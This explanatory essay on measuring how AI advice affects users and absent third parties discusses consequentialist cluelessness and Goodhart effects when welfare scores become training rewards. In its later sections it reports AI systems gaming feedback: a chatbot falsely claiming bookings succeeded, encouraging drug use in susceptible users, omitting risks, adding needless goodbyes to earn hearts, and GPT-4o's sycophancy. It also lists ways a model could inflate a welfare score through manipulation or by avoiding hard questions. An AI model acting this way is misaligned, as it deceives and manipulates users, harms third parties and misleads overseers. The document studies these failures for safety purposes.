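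Participants nevertheless preferred the flattering replies. They rated their quality 9 to 15% higher, trusted the model's integrity 6 to 9% more and were 13% more willing to return with similar questions. A company that looked only at its users' opinions would conclude that the flattering model was better. Labelling replies as AI-generated reduced people's trust in them but did not detectably change their effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends.

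Because replies were assigned at random, this is strong evidence that flattery changed what people said they would do. The study did not measure harm to the other person. Someone who refuses to apologize during a study may apologize a week later, and an apology does not always help. Nobody established who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some participants may have been right not to apologize. The study also had no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Part of the gap could come from criticism making people more apologetic than they would have been without advice.

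### Ways to reach the other people

A company could measure the effect on the other person by inviting users to take part with a partner or teammate and sending each of them a separate questionnaire. If the company assigns versions of the model to users at random, the difference in partners' average scores between versions shows how the choice of version affects partners. Both people have to be able to answer in private, and the company has to keep following couples who separate, or it will lose the cases in which the advice mattered most. The biggest problem is selection, because couples who agree to join a study together probably get on better than most, and the nurse can hardly invite a colleague whom she suspects of stealing drugs.

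Another method is to randomize whole groups instead of individuals. Suppose nurses often ask whether they owe it to their colleagues to cover shifts when someone is ill, and a new version of the model tells them that they don't. The company introduces it on half of the wards in a trial, where a random half of the nurses get it. The other wards keep the old version. The results are invented:

| Nurses | Average wellbeing |
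|---|---|
| On trial wards, with the new version | 6.8 |
| On trial wards, with the old version | 6.0 |
| On the other wards, all with the old version | 6.5 |

The new version's users gained 0.3, and the colleagues who had to cover their shifts lost 0.5. The average on the trial wards is 6.4, slightly lower than on the others. An ordinary trial would compare only the first two rows and put the gain at 0.8. The colleagues' loss is a spillover, an effect of the advice on people who did not receive it. Researchers can also give the new version to 25% of nurses on some wards and 75% on others, to see whether the spillover grows as more people follow the advice.

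This design needs the cooperation of many hospitals. People on the same ward tend to have similar scores, so each additional patient there provides less new information. If the company surveys $m$ patients per ward, and a share $\rho$ of the variation in their scores comes from differences between wards, the number of patients it needs is multiplied by

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

With 20 patients per ward and a $\rho$ of 0.05, this factor is 1.95, so each group needs 3,120 patients instead of 1,600, spread over 156 wards. Even then, the trial would miss anyone outside those wards. Managers in Iran moved the nurse who kept mixing incompatible antibiotics from her ward to a clinic. A study of her old ward would have recorded an improvement and missed any harm to the clinic's patients.

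Public records can include people who would never answer a survey. Hospitals and regulators already count infections, complaints and disciplinary cases. To use these counts, the company has to know where its users work, and enough of them must have followed the advice to affect the totals. If reporting cuts infections by 10% on one ward in 50, total infections fall by about 0.2%, and ordinary variation would hide the change. In the nurse's case the records are also suspect, because someone may have falsely recorded giving a patient a painkiller.

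A panel can represent people whom no survey reaches, such as patients too ill to answer. The company could ask former patients, and nurses who have been reported, to read anonymized cases and point out what the model's advice overlooks. The panel's members would need to be independent of the company and able to insist on changes. They could explain why pain relief matters to patients but could not find out whether patients received it.

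The Reddit forum worked as a rough panel of this kind. Its members had only the poster's account, yet they sided against the poster in all 2,000 cases. Cheng and colleagues warn that the forum's norms may reflect a particular population, though their results held up against other human judgements. The forum's verdicts suggest that an adviser can take the absent person seriously without hearing from her. In the experiments, flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or discuss her perspective. A company could check conversations for this.

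### Studying people who never agreed to it

A nurse who asks an AI system about a colleague she suspects of theft can agree to a survey, but her colleague hasn't agreed to anything. The conversation may already contain the accusation, a guess that the colleague is addicted and enough detail to identify her. If the company asks for the colleague's consent, she will learn that someone has accused her. In other cases, contact would be dangerous because, for example, a violent partner who received a questionnaire could attack the user who had asked whether to leave.

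The company could avoid singling anyone out by having the hospital survey everyone on the ward and share only the averages. But on a ward with 30 staff, the colleague's 4-point loss would lower the average by just 0.13 points.

In a trial of whole wards, patients could refuse to fill in a questionnaire, but they could not avoid being affected by the advice their nurses got. The hospital's managers would be a poor choice to consent on everyone's behalf because they may prefer that nobody reports anything. An independent ethics committee that includes patients would have less of a conflict of interest, though it would still be consenting for people who might have refused.

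These are good reasons to collect as little as possible about people outside the conversation. But a company that studies only people who can consent will have data that favour its own users, and the colleague may object to that even more strongly. Ward averages and a panel seem a reasonable compromise for a question like the nurse's. The company could learn from them whether patients are generally better off, without learning what happened to any one patient.

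### Effects that nobody could trace

Even if the company overcame all these obstacles and followed everyone on the ward for life, it would still miss nearly all the consequences, according to an argument the philosopher James Lenman published in 2000. Shiller quotes Lenman's main example in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*. A century before the birth of Jesus, in what is now southern Germany, a bandit named Richard spares a pregnant woman named Angie. She is an ancestor of Adolf Hitler, so Richard's mercy eventually leads to Hitler's crimes.

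MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* sets out the argument roughly as follows:

1. Many important acts change which people will exist, and many trivial acts do so indirectly.
2. Those people's own acts change who exists in later generations, with huge effects that nobody can predict.
3. The consequences that anyone can foresee are therefore a drop in the ocean.
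4. If the right act is the one with the best actual consequences, people can almost never know whether they are acting rightly.
5. They could not even know whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust, because that also changed who was born afterwards.
6. But people do know that he acted wrongly, so this form of consequentialism is false.

The nurse's report could easily affect which people are born. An inquiry will make some staff late getting home, and a delay of a few seconds can change which child a couple conceives.

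Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), considers two ways to dismiss the worry and rejects both. One is that effects fade with time, like ripples on a pond. She replies that a different child will do different things all her life, and those acts will affect still more births. The other is that good and bad effects cancel out. If each of $n$ independent effects is equally likely to be +1 or −1, their sum is usually not zero, and its average size is

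$$E|S_n|\approx\sqrt{\frac{2n}{\pi}}$$

After 10,000 such effects, the average imbalance is about 80 points in either direction, far larger than the 7 points in the nurse's case. Greaves concludes that nobody can be much more than 50% confident that one act will have better consequences than another.

Shiller defends a version of the fading argument that relies on chance. If you put the three of diamonds on top of a deck and then shuffle fairly, every card is still equally likely to end up on top. Similarly, if enough events between Richard's time and Hitler's were a matter of chance, sparing Angie may have made Hitler's own birth more likely without making it more likely that someone just like him would come to power. This would greatly reduce the problem, but only if many events are truly random rather than fixed by earlier causes.

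Greaves answers that people should choose by expected value, which weights each possible result by how likely it seems at the time. The nurse can imagine that her report leads to the birth of a dictator in the 22nd century, but she can equally imagine that keeping quiet does. She has no reason to think either is more likely, so together they don't change the difference in expected value between her options. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and considers it harmless.

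Greaves's answer relies on a principle of indifference, under which people give possibilities equal probability when they have no more evidence for one than another. In its general form, the principle contradicts itself. If you know only that someone will take a book from a shelf, you could give red a probability of one half by treating "red" and "not red" as equally likely, or a lower probability by treating all the colours as equally likely. Lenman therefore rejects the principle. Greaves replies that some restricted version must be right, because people rely on one whenever they expect an unfamiliar coin to land heads half the time. Elinor Mason goes further and argues that nobody could make rational decisions without it.

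Greaves is more worried by complex cluelessness, in which someone has reasons to expect large indirect benefits from one option, different reasons to expect them from the other, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. Her example is a charity that gives out bed nets against malaria. Evaluators count the young children whose deaths the nets prevent. But saving those children also affects population size, which could be good or bad for everyone else, and the total effect on others may well be larger than the benefit to the children. The arguments about overpopulation and underpopulation are not symmetrical, so the principle of indifference does not justify giving them equal weight.

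A model that advises thousands of nurses to report their colleagues would raise the same problem. Hospitals might become more honest, or nurses with addictions might hide them better and avoid treatment. Suppose the measured effects of each report are worth +7 in total, as before, and the long-run effect on hospitals is worth another +20 if they become more honest and −20 if they become more secretive. If $q$ is the probability that they become more honest, the expected value of a report is

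$$7+20q-20(1-q)=40q-13$$

Reporting is better than silence if $q$ is above about 0.33. If the evidence allows any $q$ from 0.2 to 0.7, the expected value could be anywhere from −5 to +15.

Greaves explores three rules for such cases. A liberal rule permits an option unless some alternative is better for every reasonable value of $q$, so the nurse may either report or keep quiet. A restrictive rule forbids an option if some alternative is better for at least one reasonable value, so both are wrong. Under the third rule, it is indeterminate which option is permissible. Greaves thinks the third rule best captures the discomfort people feel about such choices, but she is not sure the discomfort is justified. People face similar uncertainty when they choose a job or decide whether to have children, and most manage to decide.

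*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she thinks. Others think even the original objection proves too little. The MIT notes point out that a human life does not become less valuable because other lives are also at stake. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also called *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, adds that what matters and whether anyone can keep track of it are separate questions. In *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, Dorsey (2012) thinks cluelessness should trouble consequentialists no more than scepticism about the external world troubles people who believe in a real world.

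These replies are good arguments that cluelessness does not refute consequentialism, but they are less useful to a developer who wants to know whether the advice to report was right. Rejecting consequentialism would not remove the developer's problem either, because, as Greaves says, any plausible moral theory gives some weight to consequences.

*Clues for Consequentialists* (Burch-Brown 2014) may be the most useful reply for a developer. It argues on statistical grounds that some patterns of action tend to have better consequences than others, even though nobody can predict the results of a single act. Hospitals have long experience of nurses who report colleagues and nurses who don't, so a developer could look for such a pattern there. They have much less experience of thousands of nurses taking the same advice from one AI system, which could have different effects.

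## What happens when a welfare score becomes the training target

Suppose the developer finds such a pattern, combines hospital records and follow-up surveys into a welfare score, and uses it as the reward. Any error in the score then affects the advice nurses later get.

A welfare score can become a less accurate measure of welfare once an AI system is trained to maximize it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) show that how much worse a measure gets depends on the kind of errors it contains.

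### Choosing the best score from many

Imagine that a company compares 1,000 versions of its model. Each version has a true benefit $V$ for the people it advises and an error $X$, but the company sees only the score $U=V+X$. Suppose benefit and error are independent, and each follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$, so for the winning version

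$$E[U]\approx3.24\times\sqrt2\approx4.6\qquad\qquad E[V]\approx\tfrac12\times4.6\approx2.3$$

The winner's benefit is only half its score because benefit accounts for only half of the variation in scores. The other half is luck. Even so, the company would have a much better model than the average candidate. If it compared a million versions, the winner would score about 6.9 and have a true benefit of about 3.4. Training makes many small choices instead of one big one, but it favours lucky errors in the same way.

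Survey answers are much noisier than this. Suppose the true effects of different pieces of advice have a standard deviation of 0.05, and individual answers vary by 1 for other reasons. The share of the variance in a single answer that reflects the advice is

$$\frac{0.05^2}{0.05^2+1^2}\approx0.25\%$$

If the company averages $n$ answers for each piece of advice, the share rises to $n/(n+400)$. The table shows the results when the company picks the piece of advice with the highest average score out of 1,000.

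| Answers per piece of advice | Share that reflects the advice | Winner's score | Winner's true benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25% | 3.2 | 0.01 |
| 400 | 50% | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| 3,600 | 90% | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 96% | 0.17 | 0.16 |

So a company with enough users can overcome random noise, though the last row takes ten million questionnaires.

Averaging does not reduce errors that all the answers share. If the model soothes nurses, they may give cheerful answers regardless of how well their lives are going. If these shared errors also vary by 0.05 between pieces of advice, the true benefit of the highest-scoring advice is only 0.11, however many nurses answer.

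The result can be worse if the most soothing advice also tends to be the most harmful. Suppose the shared errors vary by 0.10 and correlate at −0.6 with true benefit. The winner then scores about 0.26, but people who take its advice end up about 0.02 worse off than they would, on average, with advice chosen at random.

Rare but enormous errors cause a different problem. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that if errors are independent of benefit and extreme ones are rare enough, demanding ever higher scores keeps increasing the benefit. But if extreme errors are much more common than extreme benefits, the benefit falls back to the average. Suppose a trick adds 10 points to the score of one of the 1,000 versions. That version will almost certainly score highest, but its expected true benefit is 0. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*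 (2024) finds that with some errors of this type, the score and the goal can become negatively correlated.

A questionnaire with a maximum score of 10 limits how large any one error can be, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward can prevent the catastrophic case. For welfare scores, shared errors are probably the greater danger.

### Higher scores without better advice

A model could raise its welfare score in at least four ways without giving better advice. None of them would require planning, because training reinforces whatever behavior preceded high scores.

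- It could lower expectations. The model tells the nurse that managers usually sack people who report. When hers merely ignore her, she is relieved and rates her life higher than she would have after an honest forecast.
- It could change the standard by which she judges, as when it persuades her that loyalty comes first and she is then content with her silence.
- It could steer her away from costly duties. The model points out that the entry may be an innocent mistake and that she has had a hard year, and suggests waiting. She avoids months of hostility, and the patients who pay for it are not in the score.
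- It could do well on easy questions and avoid hard ones. Suppose 90% of nurses ask about such things as swapping shifts and gain 0.10 from the advice, while 10% ask about matters like the false record and lose 0.50 by doing what they should. The average is 0.04. If the model declines the hard questions and the company scores only the conversations in which it gave advice, the average rises to 0.10, although no answer has improved.

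A developer can't simply forbid these moves, because each resembles something a good adviser does. Managers sometimes punish nurses who report, some false entries are innocent, and people can have good reason to revise their values. Someone has to judge whether the warning was accurate and the reasons were sound, and the score doesn't contain that information.

### Experiments with simulated users

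*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed early on how readily training produces such shortcuts. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that its developer had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. They trained the chatbot on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations, let it talk to users again, and repeated the process until ratings stopped rising.

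In one setting, users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool failed and they couldn't see the error. Users gave poor ratings when the chatbot admitted the failure, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users described a temptation, such as taking drugs, and the chatbot learned within a few rounds to encourage them because they rewarded it for doing so.

Most people would not reward that kind of encouragement, so the researchers made only some users susceptible. Even when just 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while advising everyone else appropriately. It identified them from cues in their background descriptions, and the result held when the descriptions did not call them gullible.

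A third setting comes closest to using outcome data. Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and gave their later ratings after deciding. The simulation made those who went ahead enjoy it and give higher ratings. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, which made users more likely to go ahead. Williams and colleagues concede that this set-up is unrealistic, but it shows that asking people for ratings after they have acted does not protect them if the harm comes even later.

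They also let some of the trained chatbots write out their reasoning before replying. The reasoning almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing. A company that trained a model on welfare scores therefore couldn't treat the model's expressions of concern as evidence that its advice was good.

The experiments had no human users, and the researchers chose situations where they expected trouble. The results show what a model can learn when some users reward bad advice, but not how many real people do so.

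### What companies found with real users

Meta has since tested a similar reward on the public. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to predict whether a reply from Meta's chatbot would get a heart, which users gave to about 0.1% of replies. The researchers chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. At first the model looked excellent. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate of hearts across ten versions of the chatbot that had not been trained to earn them.

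The researchers then added the prediction to a reward that already covered helpfulness and safety, and randomly assigned each user to one of three versions.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often gave a heart as they left, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to get one. The chatbot trained with the highest weight on hearts began to end conversations for no reason, sometimes saying goodbye in every reply. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. An adviser trained this way might wish the nurse well without asking how she knows the record is false.

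OpenAI had a more public failure in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began the release on Thursday 24 April and realised by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

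The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because they can favour agreeable answers. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, its account doesn't establish how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

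The checks before release failed too. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users had responded well. OpenAI therefore relied on users' approval both to train the model and to decide whether to release it, and this could have misled the company both times.

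### How much of the flattery comes from feedback

Models may flatter people partly because people reward flattery. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that preference training increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are over-represented among those with high rewards. Two other studies from 2026 suggest that this explains less of the problem than many researchers had assumed.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human preferences. In all three, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one more often than it was less agreeable, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Much of this was harmless, because people often preferred agreement when the user was right. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the margin in favour of agreement was 23.4 points in a collection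 of votes from the public and −2.3 in one designed to study diverse values. Whether feedback rewards bad moral advice may therefore depend heavily on whom a company asks and how.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three small open models. Before preference training, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after it. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. This is good evidence that removing user ratings from the reward would not produce a frank adviser. We can infer little from it about welfare scores, because none of these models had been trained on one.

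Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found a risk in asking another model to judge whether advice is good for people, as a company might do if it can't wait three months for a survey. They picked out values, such as empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an automated judge favour agreement. Training a small model with a judge that emphasized these values produced about three percentage points more inappropriate agreement than training with one that played them down. The effect is modest, and randomly chosen values increased agreement in some cases and reduced it in others, but a criterion like "supports the user's wellbeing" could produce a similar increase.

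### Whether delayed measures are harder to game

After the withdrawal, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and said OpenAI would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. In August 2025, OpenAI said it had changed how it used feedback and was improving how it measured long-term usefulness.

Measuring welfare later removes some opportunities to raise the score by deceiving users. A chatbot that lies about a flight booking gets a good rating at first, but a terrible one after the user discovers the lie at the airport. If the model tells the nurse that her managers will protect her and they don't, she will know within three months, much as the shoppers in the hindsight experiment found out about their televisions. Some delayed outcomes, such as infections on the ward, also don't depend on what she believes.

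But a longer period also gives the model more time to influence the person who will do the rating. If it persuades her that loyalty comes first, three months of further conversation could strengthen that belief. Williams and colleagues note that other researchers expect manipulation to be worst when training rewards distant results. Harmful behaviour didn't increase much in their own attempts with up to ten steps, but the training was so unstable that this is weak evidence.

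In practice, training may also remove the delay. A developer can't wait three months after every trial answer, so it would train a reward model to predict the three-month score from the conversation. The language model can then exploit the predictor's mistakes immediately. If nurses who thanked the language model usually fared well later, it could learn to get nurses to thank it. Meta's researchers chose hearts as a short-term signal because they were linked to a longer-term one, and the chatbot learned to say goodbye to get them. Han and colleagues add that very long-term signals, such as whether users come back, can be much harder to predict.

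Delayed measures, like hindsight simulation, therefore seem better at detecting false forecasts than at detecting changes in what people value, so they would be a partial improvement.

The most developed case for training on long-term benefit comes from Ashton Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*. They want AI companies to offer at least one mode, which users would have to choose, that aims at long-term wellbeing instead of immediate approval. They describe three kinds of training signal:

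1. The cheapest are features of a single reply that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as encouraging someone to see another person's perspective. Researchers would first have to check that these features predict outcomes that matter.
2. A model could predict how a conversation will eventually turn out from its early part, so that training gets feedback at each step.
3. The most expensive is to compare whole courses of conversation and prefer those that end in less regret or greater clarity, which means collecting results over time.

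The paper proposes using follow-up surveys for evaluation first, and for training only after validating them. It also proposes limits on specific failures, such as unjustified agreement and manipulation, and constraints on harm to other people. Critics object that follow-ups are noisy, invade privacy and impose someone's idea of a good life. The paper replies that companies already optimize for engagement, which also affects people's lives and which nobody audits, and that users could leave the mode at any time. This is a fair answer for users, but a weaker one for the nurse's patients, who can't leave the mode. The paper proposes constraints that would protect them but doesn't test any.

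### Defences against gaming

One defence is to use several measures. If the company in the first example averaged four scores with independent errors, the winner's true benefit would rise from 2.3 to 2.9. If the four scores shared half of their error variance, the benefit would rise only to 2.5. One nurse's answers to four questions would share most of their errors, so the company would do better to combine her answers with complaints of untreated pain and an expert's reading of the conversation.

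Adding measures can also make things worse. OpenAI found that a new reward signal weakened one that had been working. Meta's chatbot learned to add goodbyes that attracted heart reactions, even though its reward also covered helpfulness and safety. Han and colleagues suggest counting hearts only for replies that already score high on helpfulness. A developer could similarly give no credit for the nurse's satisfaction when an answer ignores the patients.

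The company could also keep some measures out of training and use them to check the result. This works only if the withheld measures cover what went wrong. Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity on their manipulative chatbots and often found little change. For the chatbot that targeted 2% of users, they found no difference from the original. A withheld measure also becomes a target, though a weaker one, if the company keeps releasing whichever version scores best on it. Under the earlier assumptions, the best of ten versions would score about 2.2 but have a true benefit of about 1.1.

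Developers commonly limit the optimization by subtracting a penalty from the reward that grows as the model's answers diverge from those it gave before. Kwa and colleagues show that this can fail completely when extreme errors are common. The two reward models they examined did not seem to have that problem, but they doubt that errors are independent of benefit in practice. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes penalties for answers whose reward the developer can't estimate reliably. For rare questions like the nurse's, such a penalty would mostly leave the old advice in place, which seems sensible when there is little evidence against it.

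*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proposes a rule that stops preference training from making a model more sycophantic than it was before that training. If Yang and colleagues are right, though, preference training adds little sycophancy to what the model already has, so the rule would leave most of it in place.

Another option is to stop training early. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes over-optimization as a process in which the true objective improves and then gets worse while the reward keeps rising. Meta's researchers could tell that a weight of 0.3 was too high because they could recognize a pointless goodbye. To find the same turning point in moral advice, a developer would need a way to tell when the advice had started to get worse, and it turned to welfare scores because it had no way to do that.

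Filtering bad examples out of the training data has a similar weakness. When Williams and colleagues used a second model to remove harmful conversations, the booking chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk people out of making them, for instance by mentioning bad weather in New York. Advice that the nurse drop the matter could also pass such a filter.

The remaining option is to use the scores only for audit, as in the fourth view. This greatly reduces the pressure, because a company might compare ten versions a year but adjusts a model thousands of times in training. Some pressure remains if the results influence which versions are released. OpenAI released its GPT-4o update partly because a trial with users went well, and it has since committed to blocking a release based on testers' doubts even when such trials look good.

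An auditor who reads only the conversations of people whose scores fell would miss the most successful gaming of the score. If the model persuaded a nurse to stay silent, for example, the nurse's score would probably rise. The auditor should therefore also read a sample of conversations from people whose scores rose.
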